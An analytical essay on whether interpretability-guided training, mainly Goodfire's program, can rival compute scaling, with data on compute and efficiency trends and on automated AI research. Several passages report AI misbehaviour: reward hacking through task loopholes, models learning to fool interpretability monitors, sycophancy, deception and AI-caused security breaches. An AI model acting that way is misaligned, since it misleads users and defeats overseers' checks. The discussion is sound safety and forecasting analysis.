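McGrath has a different objection to projecting out a concept, which would apply even if no two features overlapped. The training text is still full of pirate words, and a model that expects ordinary English keeps making errors on them, so training on each new example reinforces whatever reduces those errors. If the developer blocks the pirate feature at one layer, the model can learn pirate speech at a later layer or develop a new pattern for the same concept. The edit doesn't prevent this relearning, which can happen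 over many steps, while overlap can damage a lesson the developer wanted in just one.

Goodfire's rule is therefore to avoid fighting gradient descent, the standard training algorithm. Developers should change the training conditions so that learning the unwanted lesson no longer improves the model's training performance, rather than block the update.

McGrath's main example is inoculation prompting. Some training tasks have loopholes that let a model earn a reward by cheating. If its instructions forbid cheating, the reward also teaches it to ignore instructions. So developers tell the model that cheating is allowed in this task. Cheating then no longer breaks its instructions, and the reward is less likely to make it cheat in general. For the pirate texts, a developer could add the instruction "answer like a pirate" during training and leave it out afterwards. With that instruction the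 model already predicts pirate words, so they cause little error, and more of what it learns is arithmetic. Preventative steering works in a similar way inside the network. Developers add the unwanted feature to the activations during training, so the model learns less of it, and stop adding it when training ends.

These methods make it plausible that developers can choose which lessons a model learns from an example. But inoculation prompting doesn't require anyone to look inside the model, so its success isn't evidence for interpretability. McGrath replies that a fixed instruction applies to every example, including those with no loophole to exploit. A system that reads gradients could identify which examples need treatment and what kind. This seems right, but it makes interpretability one part of the method, and developers would have to compare it with cheaper ways to find the troublesome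 examples, such as having a language model read them.

The last step, selection, is the hardest for outsiders to judge. McGrath writes that some algorithms can keep the arithmetic and drop the pirate, but he doesn't say which one Goodfire would use. In the March interview, he and Balsam said they were holding back some methods, partly for commercial reasons and partly in case the methods proved dangerous.

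### What is still missing

McGrath acknowledges that much remains to be done. Sparse autoencoders treat concepts as separate directions, but models often arrange related concepts in curves and other shapes. The days of the week, for example, lie roughly on a circle. A developer who wants to change how a model handles dates would want to change the whole circle at once. With today's tools, they might correct only Monday, leaving Tuesday unchanged until it appears in the training data.

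Developers also need to understand circuits, because the same concept can contribute to both useful and harmful behavior. In March, McGrath discussed models that flatter their users. To flatter someone, a model has to infer some of what that person is thinking, but it needs the same ability to work out what they are asking for, so removing the ability would make the model much worse. The developer has to find where the model uses it for flattery and change only that. McGrath says researchers are only beginning to succeed at understanding circuits. He also wants tools that work on weights as well as activations.

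Training also changes the model, so a feature's label may be accurate at the start and wrong later, as the parts of the network adapt to each other. When a model learns from long tasks, developers cannot calculate an ordinary gradient through the random choices it makes, and it produces more material than current tools can interpret. McGrath says little work has been done on this, although he considers it crucial for staying relevant to the most advanced models. It may be the most important gap for the forecast, because developers now rely heavily on training on long tasks to build reasoning models and agents.

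Goodfire's current algorithms can teach or remove fairly simple behavior, speed up some kinds of generalization and rewire small circuits. The long-term aim is to specify any complex computation and have training reliably produce it. McGrath adds that researchers still need to learn why the techniques work and whether they work as well in larger models.

In August, Balsam compared the situation to an old software project that engineers have learned to read but can't yet reorganize. His company, Goodfire, looked into why models approve of someone driving home after four drinks when everyone else has had eight. A researcher there traced the answer to one neuron that responded too weakly to the number of drinks, and strengthening that neuron fixed the answer. Balsam still calls such adjustments cheating, because they show what caused the mistake but don't produce a model in which the neuron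 responds correctly by itself.

McGrath thinks the method can become useful before all these problems are solved. Current tools can detect and shape broad traits such as caution or wordiness, and researchers can measure progress by checking whether training produces the result they wanted. This is a sensible way to develop the technology, but making a model less wordy doesn't necessarily make it more capable, and the forecast depends mostly on the harder part of the program.

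A safety objection could also delay adoption. If developers train a model against an interpretability tool, the model may learn to fool the tool, and they would lose a way of checking for dangerous behavior. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, asks whether choosing among parts of a gradient avoids this problem, and leaves the question open. In a discussion on *themanxloiner's shortform*, a commenter defended the cycle of guessing and checking that McGrath wants to replace, because it offers some assurance that nobody is optimizing a model's internals to look good. McGrath suggests using one set of tools for training and a different set for testing, but in March he said that developers should not yet use these techniques to train the most advanced models.

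### The company and its product

Goodfire has a financial interest in the forecast. It published the essay on February 5, 2026, the same day it announced a $150 million investment at a valuation of $1.25 billion. In the announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, the company says intentional design will lead to a "paradigm shift" in how developers train and deploy models. Goodfire had raised $7 million in 2024. In April 2025 it raised another $50 million from investors including Anthropic, as it described in *Announcing our $50M Series A*.

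These sums reflect investors' hopes, which may differ. Goodfire also studies scientific models to extract discoveries from them, for example about Alzheimer's disease. In the comments on *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* (2026), one reader couldn't see where more than $1.2 billion in profits would come from unless Goodfire helped to train the most advanced models. Another replied that scientific discoveries might be lucrative, or that investors might be speculating.

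In March, Balsam said that Goodfire's contracts start in the seven figures and that much of its work adapting models for customers still used more traditional training techniques. The company now also sells Silico, a research platform in which an AI agent plans and runs experiments on a customer's model. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises that Silico can find faults, improve predictions and help models generalize from less data. *Understand and debug your AI model* advertises that training guided by interpretability cut one language model's hallucinations by 58%.

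An individual subscription to Silico costs $1,000 a month. Balsam said this pays for five to ten experiments a week and that Goodfire wasn't making significant money on it. Labenz, citing a study that put the cost of AI work at about 3% of the human equivalent, compared the subscription to a researcher paid $30,000 a month. This compares only prices and doesn't show that Silico does a researcher's work or that its experiments lead to better models. Among early users, Prime Intellect is using it to automate post-training, and one user edited a model's weights to rescue a reinforcement learning run in which the model had got stuck on the same first word. If Silico makes such work routine, it could help many developers a little, which would support the weaker versions of the forecast.

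OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and had several developers as customers.

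In November OpenAI instead brought in Goodfire as one of four outside assessors, to monitor training runs and look for unexpected behavior. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice but noted that the assessors get less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI evidently values interpretability for finding out what went wrong in a model. Its interest is much weaker evidence that interpretability will make models more capable.

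McGrath writes that Goodfire is not trying to build a general superintelligence, and that he doesn't want to help create one through self-improving AI. He wants to extract new knowledge from specialized scientific models, such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold, and to give developers better ways to align the general models they are already building. In August, Balsam also denied that the company was secretly working on self-improving AI, and said that ideally developers would build perhaps one more generation of models and then pause for a while. So if intentional design becomes a main driver of general AI progress, it will probably be because larger developers adopt it for a purpose Goodfire says it doesn't share.

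## The view that compute and general methods will stay in front

Any large developer that might adopt intentional design can already improve its models dependably by using more compute. People who expect this to continue rely on a historical argument about which AI methods last and on measurements of where recent progress came from.

### What the Bitter Lesson claims

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to work as if the amount available to them were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve performance. But over slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it perform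 better.

His first example is chess, where most researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Go followed about 20 years later, with programs that combined search with learning by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract, and deep learning then did better with even less built-in knowledge. Vision researchers replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes with networks that make only a few general assumptions, such as that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture.

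Sutton claims less than "scale is all you need", as his argument is sometimes summarized, because the methods he favors, search and learning, are themselves ideas that somebody had to think of. He accepts that built-in knowledge helps in the short term and needn't conflict with using more computation. He argues that it usually does in practice, because researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other, and because built-in knowledge complicates a method in ways that make it harder to scale. He chose his cases himself, and all of them support his argument.

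Sutton doesn't discuss interpretability, but his argument implies that researchers who look inside a network and then hand-build what they find into the next one would be making the mistake he describes. He also thinks the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so developers should build in only the methods that can discover those contents. If he's right, Benzon's hope of indexing what a model knows looks doubtful, and so does any plan in which people have to decide which of millions of features a model should learn.

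### Two replies from interpretability researchers

McGrath thinks intentional design is consistent with the Bitter Lesson. In Goodfire's essay, he calls backpropagation, the procedure that calculates gradients, the most general object in neural network training. Intentional design adds computation to that procedure by using models to judge what the network would learn from each example.

This is a good answer to the charge of hand-building, because training and language models carry out every step, and each step could improve as models improve. But developers still select lessons using labels in human language, so they can only choose among lessons that a person or a model can name. Using a lot of compute also isn't enough, because developers will want to know whether the method keeps improving results as compute grows, and whether it beats using the same compute for additional ordinary training.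 So far, the better return to scale is only McGrath's prediction.

If training compute grows fivefold a year, a method that cuts the compute needed by a constant factor of ten provides a one-time gain equal to about 17 months of growth. That gain would be valuable, because developers would keep it as they added more compute. But to become the main driver of AI progress, interpretability would have to produce such gains repeatedly, or produce one that grows with compute.

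Potts instead denies that proposals based on interpretability have to be highly customized. His example is position encodings, which tell a transformer where each word stands in a text. Some early models learned a separate list of numbers for every position, so a model trained on texts of 2,000 words had learned nothing about position 2,001. Potts argues that scaling up absolute encodings like these would not have been enough. Later schemes represent the distance between words instead. In rotary encoding, now a common choice, the model rotates each word's list of numbers by an angle proportional to its position. When it compares a word at position m with a word at position n, the result is

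(R(mθ) q) · (R(nθ) k) = q · R((n − m)θ) k

where q and k are the two words' lists, R is a rotation and θ is a fixed angle. Only the distance n − m remains on the right-hand side, so the model compares two words five places apart in the same way anywhere in the text.

Nobody had to tell the model anything about grammar, and the assumption is as general as the ones Sutton accepts in modern vision networks, so Potts is right that findings about networks need not bring in human assumptions about the world. But his example doesn't show that such findings can compete with compute. Gundlach and colleagues found only a small saving from newer position encodings in small models. Most of the benefit comes with very long texts, which take a great deal of compute to process. Better encodings gave developers a new way to use compute, which fits the view that interpretability assists scaling.

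### How much of the progress came from compute

Epoch AI is a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI progress. As of November 2026, its *Trends in AI* gives the growth rates below. The last column is calculated from those rates.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train the most advanced language models | 5× | 1.4 years |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | 1.8 years |
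| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 2.5 years |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 5.8 years |

The first figure is fairly solid. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold, and the total increase since 2020 is about 10,000-fold. In the table, the growth in compute is roughly the growth in cost multiplied by the growth in performance per dollar. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computation accounts for only about a quarter of the increase, and bigger budgets account for the rest. Sutton's argument depends on computation getting cheaper, which may well continue for decades. But the recent pace of scaling depends mostly on budgets, which no company can raise 3.5-fold every year for long. So the Bitter Lesson could hold in the long run even if scaling slowed sharply within a few years.

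Efficiency is much harder to measure. Researchers either find models from different years that reach the same score and compare their training compute, or fit a statistical model to compute, capability and date. Both methods are less reliable because developers rarely publish how much compute they used. Anson Ho, who has produced some of these estimates, reviews them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and finds estimates of efficiency growth from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess, which includes gains from better data and post-training, is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for recent years.

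*Algorithmic progress in language models*, an earlier paper by Ho, found that compute had contributed more than efficiency over the previous decade. But if compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold, compute accounts for about 41% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. Its share is 70% at the low end of Ho's range for efficiency growth and 29% at the high end, so the measurements don't support the claim that compute clearly dominates current progress.

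Efficiency, however, covers more than one line of research. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Han tried to measure how much of the gain comes from data and how much from model recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe and one public text collection, then trained small models on combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the oldest data to the newest helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase.

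The gains partly overlap. Both changes together were worth about 15 times as much compute, well below the 44 times that multiplying their separate gains would give. The split between them is therefore rough. It also comes from small models, which probably benefit more from careful filtering because they have less capacity to absorb low-quality data. If Ho's tenfold yearly gain divides in the same proportion, data would contribute about 4.5-fold a year and model design about 2.2-fold, and compute would be narrowly ahead of each.

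Patel and Han also warn against concluding that model research mattered little. As runs get bigger, training becomes unstable, memory runs out and chips are idle while they wait for data. They think much of the value of model research came from removing these obstacles so that developers could use more compute, a benefit that doesn't show up as a saving in a small experiment.

### Why it matters that some gains grow with scale

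Gundlach and colleagues tested refinements to the transformer by changing one component of a small model at a time, and most cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Combining the changes they studied, including the move from the LSTM, cut it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7. Even with generous allowances for improvements they hadn't tested, the total stayed below a factor of 100, far short of the estimated 22,000.

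They explain most of the gap by the fact that some gains grow with compute. Extrapolating to the amounts that developers used in 2023, they get a total of 3,360:

- The move from the LSTM to the transformer contributes a factor of 352, or 72% of the total on a logarithmic scale.
- A better balance between model size and data contributes 3.7, or 16%. Developers had followed a 2020 recipe that favored larger models, and in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed that they should increase model size and data equally. The two recipes nearly agree for small runs and drift apart for large ones.
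- Everything else contributes 2.6, or 12%.

The mathematics is short. Suppose the old design follows L − L₀ = A · C^(−α) and the new one L − L₀ = B · C^(−β), with β larger than α. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute the old design would need to match a new model trained with compute C. Divided by C, this is the compute-equivalent gain:

gain(C) = (A/B)^(1/α) · C^(β/α − 1)

If α is 0.1 and β is 0.13, the gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A design that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 30 at one scale would cut it by a factor of about 240 at a thousand times that compute, even if nobody had a new idea. Statistics that track efficiency by year would still show an eightfold improvement in algorithms.

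This seriously weakens the case that ideas can replace compute. If developers stopped adding compute, they would keep the savings they already had but stop getting further gains from this source. Gundlach and colleagues think algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold at very small scales, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring in ten years. Compute also helps researchers discover such ideas, because a design with a better exponent may look no better than existing designs, or even worse, in a small test.

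The same result also counts against relying on compute alone, since switching from LSTMs to transformers saved so much of it. Ideas that improve the exponent seem rare and extremely valuable, and interpretability might help find the next one. For example, an explanation of why transformers scale better than LSTMs could help researchers recognize other promising designs before running large tests.

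Ho points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, so the results had to be extrapolated about five orders of magnitude to reach the largest scales in question. A better-tuned LSTM might also have narrowed the gap, and the work ends in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training. The figure of 352 is less certain than the general point that some designs make better use of added compute than others.

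### The wall that developers reported in 2024

In late 2024 several developers seemed to be running out of gains from scale. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, OpenAI staff said a new model called Orion had matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training, but then improved far less than they had hoped. Google staff described similar disappointments with Gemini, and Anthropic delayed its largest Claude 3.5 model. One cause was a shortage of good new text. OpenAI had tried adding text written by AI models, but this made Orion too similar to earlier models. Sam Altman replied that "there is no wall", while Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, said the age of scaling was over.

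These reports concerned pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The Centre for Future Generations' *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* argued at the time that compute could remain central even if pre-training had stalled, because developers had found other ways to use compute. In reinforcement learning, more compute lets a model make more attempts at harder problems. OpenAI's o1 had also shown that a model could do better by working longer before answering.

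More computation at run time can help a lot by letting a model attempt a problem many times. If a model solves a problem in 5% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. But something has to recognize the correct attempt, which is much easier in mathematics than in a field like business planning. The two methods also support each other, since a model that finds more correct answers by working longer provides more successes to train on.

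Progress sped up after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that on some benchmarks reasoning was as big an improvement as the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would, though reasoning models cost much more to run.

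Two recent cases suggest that a change of method can matter more than added training compute for a year or two. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and according to Epoch AI its successor, GPT-5, used less training compute. OpenAI had concentrated instead on post-training a smaller model. In February 2026, Ho noted that capabilities had improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation.

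Defenders of scaling can answer that the new methods are ways to use compute, and in this case they are right. But if they count every such method as scaling, their view becomes as hard to refute as Benzon's claim about breakthroughs. It is fairer to credit a new method with the improvement at equal compute, and to credit compute with what developers gain by using more of it afterwards. Nobody outside the companies has the figures to separate these gains for reasoning models.

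Pre-training also continues. FutureSearch reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced in July 2026 that it had begun its most ambitious pre-training run yet. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article from the news site Transformer, finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, even though several prominent researchers have left to pursue other approaches.

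### Google's account of its own progress

In an October 2026 safety report, Google DeepMind said its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above trend on the internal index of 92 tests it uses to track improvement. The company attributed this to increased investment and computing power. It did not credit automated research, even though AI was writing more than 75% of its production code. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian news article, the index has risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 30% faster, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

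This is useful evidence because Google knows what it changed and could have offered a more exciting explanation. But it is a judgment about one model, not an experiment, and "investment" could include hiring people who found better methods. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, but interpretability is not part of either.

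Google's spending suggests that it expects compute to remain valuable. Mathur puts Alphabet's planned spending for 2026 at about $205 billion, up from an earlier figure of $190 billion. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* that the company was giving up cloud revenue in the short term to keep enough compute for its most advanced models. He added that everyone in the industry was short of compute and wished they had planned for twice as much. Because these choices cost Google money, they are stronger evidence than a forecast. But much of the spending pays for serving customers, which could by itself require more data centers.

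Google's leaders don't think compute is enough. Pichai thinks some scarcity is good for researchers because it pushes them toward more efficient algorithms. In May 2025, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin guessed that algorithms would probably contribute even more than compute (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics*). He compared AI to simulations of how stars and planets move under gravity, where better algorithms had brought larger gains than faster computers.

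### What could still end the trend

Developers have already committed to substantial further growth in computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Epoch AI expects current trends to continue through 2030, but several of them cannot continue together for much longer.

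Training compute grows fivefold a year, while the computing power of chips sold grows only 2.5-fold. A developer can keep up the faster rate for a while by doubling its share of the world's chips every year. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. But a developer that starts with an eighth of the supply would need all of it after three years.

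Longer training runs have also contributed about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects this might end around 2027, because at some point a developer does better to wait for improved chips and methods than to let an old run continue. If runs stopped getting longer, compute growth would fall from fivefold a year to about threefold, unless developers used more chips to make up the difference.

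Cost is another limit on scaling. In 2024 Amodei put the cost of training the latest models at up to $100 million and thought it could reach $100 billion within a few years. At 3.5-fold growth a year, that increase would take about five and a half years. One training run would then cost about half of what Alphabet plans to spend in 2026. Investors may pay for this if revenue grows quickly enough, but one disappointing generation of models could change their minds.

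Power is a constraint partly because new capacity takes so long to build. The largest data centers are approaching a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and take around two years to build. Pichai said that Google's compute in 2026 reflected decisions he had made in 2024. If demand or methods change faster than this, developers will have too much or too little capacity, or have it in the wrong place.

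Data may run short sooner. Most of the text collections that Patel and Han tested were selected from the same web crawl, and developers can only filter a fixed stock so many times. AI-written text may extend that stock, but Patel and Han did not test how well this works. Developers may also need records of people or AI systems doing practical jobs, and these take time to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that such shortages would slow rapid progress but not prevent it.

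If budgets stopped growing, growth in compute would slow to about 1.5-fold a year, the rate at which chips get cheaper. Interpretability would then need a far smaller yearly gain to overtake compute, though it would still have to contribute more than work on data and other algorithms. But the slowdown would also shrink the efficiency gains that depend on scale and leave researchers with less compute to test new designs. Interpretability could therefore become the main driver even if AI as a whole were improving much more slowly than it is now.

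## The view that other research will take over from scaling

Several prominent researchers expect scaling to stop being the main driver of AI progress, but they are not working on interpretability as its successor. Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research, when people tried many ideas to see what worked. He described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, because companies had found a recipe that reliably gave better results with more compute and data, and it was a much safer investment than research. Sutskever thinks the field is now returning to research, with far bigger computers.

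Sutskever doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. In the simple scaling law with α = 0.1, such an increase would cut the part of the loss above the floor by about 37%, a real but limited improvement. Days later he clarified that scaling would keep improving models but that something important would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025).

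### What Sutskever thinks is missing

Sutskever's main complaint is that models are much worse than people at generalizing, or applying what they have learned to new situations. He imagines two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. He expects the student who practiced less to have the better career, and thinks today's models are like the one who practiced more. Developers may add to the problem by choosing reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the benchmarks they want to do well on.

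People also learn from far less experience than AI models do. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, for example. Evolution might explain this, since our ancestors needed good eyesight and coordination for millions of years, but it can hardly explain why people are so good at learning mathematics and programming. Sutskever concludes that people probably have a better way of learning, not just better built-in knowledge.

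Sutskever thinks it would help to use a value function, which estimates partway through a task how well the task is going. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, whereas a model trained only on final results learns nothing until the game ends. But he believes developers could achieve the same results more slowly without a value function, so it wouldn't solve the problem of generalization. He has ideas about what would, but won't discuss them publicly.

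Nothing he has described requires looking inside a model. His evidence comes from how models and people behave, and he expects that developers can train a value function with ordinary deep learning.

One of Sutskever's examples is already dated. He described a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another Claude model. Sutskever could still be right, because a model can become more reliable through more practice and still learn less from each example than a person does.

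Sutskever also argues that finding a new idea takes much less compute than building the best possible system with it. No experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs, which he reckons equal about two of today's. Patel replied that people adopted the transformer widely only after testing it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed.

### World models, continual learning and new architectures

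Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants to change what models learn to predict. Language models predict words, and many video models predict pixels, including details that don't affect what happens next. His Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) instead compresses what it observes into an abstract description and makes predictions about that. A second system would take actions and learn from their consequences. Transformer reports that a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved objects it had never seen. LeCun's startup, AMI Labs, hopes to build world models that can predict the effects of many kinds of action, so that an AI system could plan long tasks and learn with less trial and error. So far this works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

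LeCun is proposing a different training objective, and developers can test it without knowing how the resulting network works. But interpretability could help check his premise by showing whether existing networks have already learned a model of the world. In the August interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam described a vision model in which a small set of directions tracked a walking wolf's body and its position in three dimensions. Goodfire also recovered the evolutionary tree of life from a model trained on genomes. Neither model was a chatbot, so these findings don't show whether LeCun is right about language models.

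World models also have support at Google. Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind until August 2026, said in Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* that artificial general intelligence will have to understand the physical world. He thought planning with images would almost certainly be necessary. World models may therefore add to large language models rather than replace them.

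Sara Hooker, who runs the startup Adaption Labs, is more concerned that models stop learning once developers release them. In the Indian Express article *Making models bigger won’t get us far, AI must adapt like humans*, she points out that people keep learning after they leave secondary school. Her company wants to build models that continue to learn from new data and change their behavior as soon as users give feedback. Today, she says, continual learning mostly means retraining on more data, which takes a lot of compute. Adaption Labs is therefore also working on methods that change a model's weights without gradients, or that change how it chooses each word.

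Hooker's approach leaves more room for interpretability than LeCun's, because anyone who edits weights directly needs a way to decide which ones to change. But a program could find useful edits by trying many of them, and people can change how a model chooses words without understanding its internals.

Hooker also says that reinforcement learning gives larger returns than pre-training for much less compute, and that good ideas therefore now matter more than having the most GPUs. Sutskever had heard that companies were already using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. If so, Hooker could still be right about the returns, but developers with the most compute would keep much of their advantage.

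In March 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman bet that someone will find a new architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of scaling, quotes the remark with some omissions in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* and treats it as a retreat from scaling. But Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, so another invention of this kind could make scaling more attractive. In the quoted passage, Altman does not say which weakness the new architecture would fix or that finding it requires interpretability. Marcus takes him to mean that he would look for it with AI's help.

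### Why cheap experiments could make understanding less necessary

AI agents that do research could in principle discover a better architecture, a value function or a way for models to keep learning after release, so automated AI research is a stronger rival to interpretability than any single successor to scaling. Anthropic argues that ideas like the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Its models are getting very good at this work. Before each release, the company asks a model to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

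Working out why a model fails can reduce the number of experiments needed to fix it. If agents can run thousands of experiments, developers have less reason to do this first, because they can test every plausible remedy and keep the one that works best.

How far this goes depends on the work that agents can't do. Suppose people must do a share h of the work themselves and agents do the rest s times as fast. If the steps happen one after another, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

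1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If h is 5% and s is 10, the factor is about 7. Even infinitely fast agents couldn't raise it above 20, and a shortage of compute could keep it much lower.

Developers' recent statements suggest that people still do an important share of AI research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, although researchers also had much more compute. Agents could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

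Google's two statements from late 2026 support different conclusions. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures of capability, mostly in programming and mathematics. Answers in those fields are easy to check, so the speedup may not extend to other tasks.

### What automated researchers achieved in August 2026

The best evidence for automated trial and error comes from a study of alignment failures, cases where a model behaves in ways its developers don't want. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested ten such failures, including deception and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users who are wrong). Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure. Each agent surveyed the literature and then proposed a training method. It used the method on a small open model for about 30 minutes on one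 GPU, saw the score and tried again, repeating this for up to 48 hours. The agents could build on each other's results, but they couldn't train on the tests or copy answers from a stronger model.

On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five such scores, which rewarded methods that helped on every test. For example, a method that achieved 64% of the possible improvement on one test and 4% on another would get √(0.64 × 0.04), or 16%, rather than the ordinary average of 34%. The evaluators also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

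For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the original size. Claude Sonnet 5 later spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It raised that model's score in a safety audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training.

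Twenty-eight safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to develop each one. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement and the human researchers 20%, according to Anthropic's summary. But the human researchers couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. The comparison shows the value of making many attempts more clearly than it shows that agents have better ideas. Still, expert guidance added little here, since agents that started from a human proposal did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

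The study also found limits to trial and error. When methods were scored on a single test of prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), the winner achieved 71% of the possible improvement on that test but 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. Even with several tests, more searching didn't always help. A middling method for reducing deception did about as well as the winner in an audit that simulates conversations with the model. Someone who understood why a method worked might have been able to predict where it would fail.

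Chen and colleagues tried to preserve the models' general capabilities, not to improve them, so their results are only indirect evidence about what will drive AI progress. They also expect slower progress on failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days, because each attempt would take much longer.

### Whether models can choose good research

When experiments are slow or hard to score, someone has to judge which ones are worth running. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models do this for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten safety researchers rated them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other. Other researchers' ratings favored the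 same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose that proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Most other models did no better than chance, although with so few pairs each score could easily be off by 10 percentage points. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. A common mistake was giving too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it.

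The test measures agreement with experts, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research. Experts' judgment may not be very reliable. Before Baig and colleagues introduced discussion and removed the less confident ratings, researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time.

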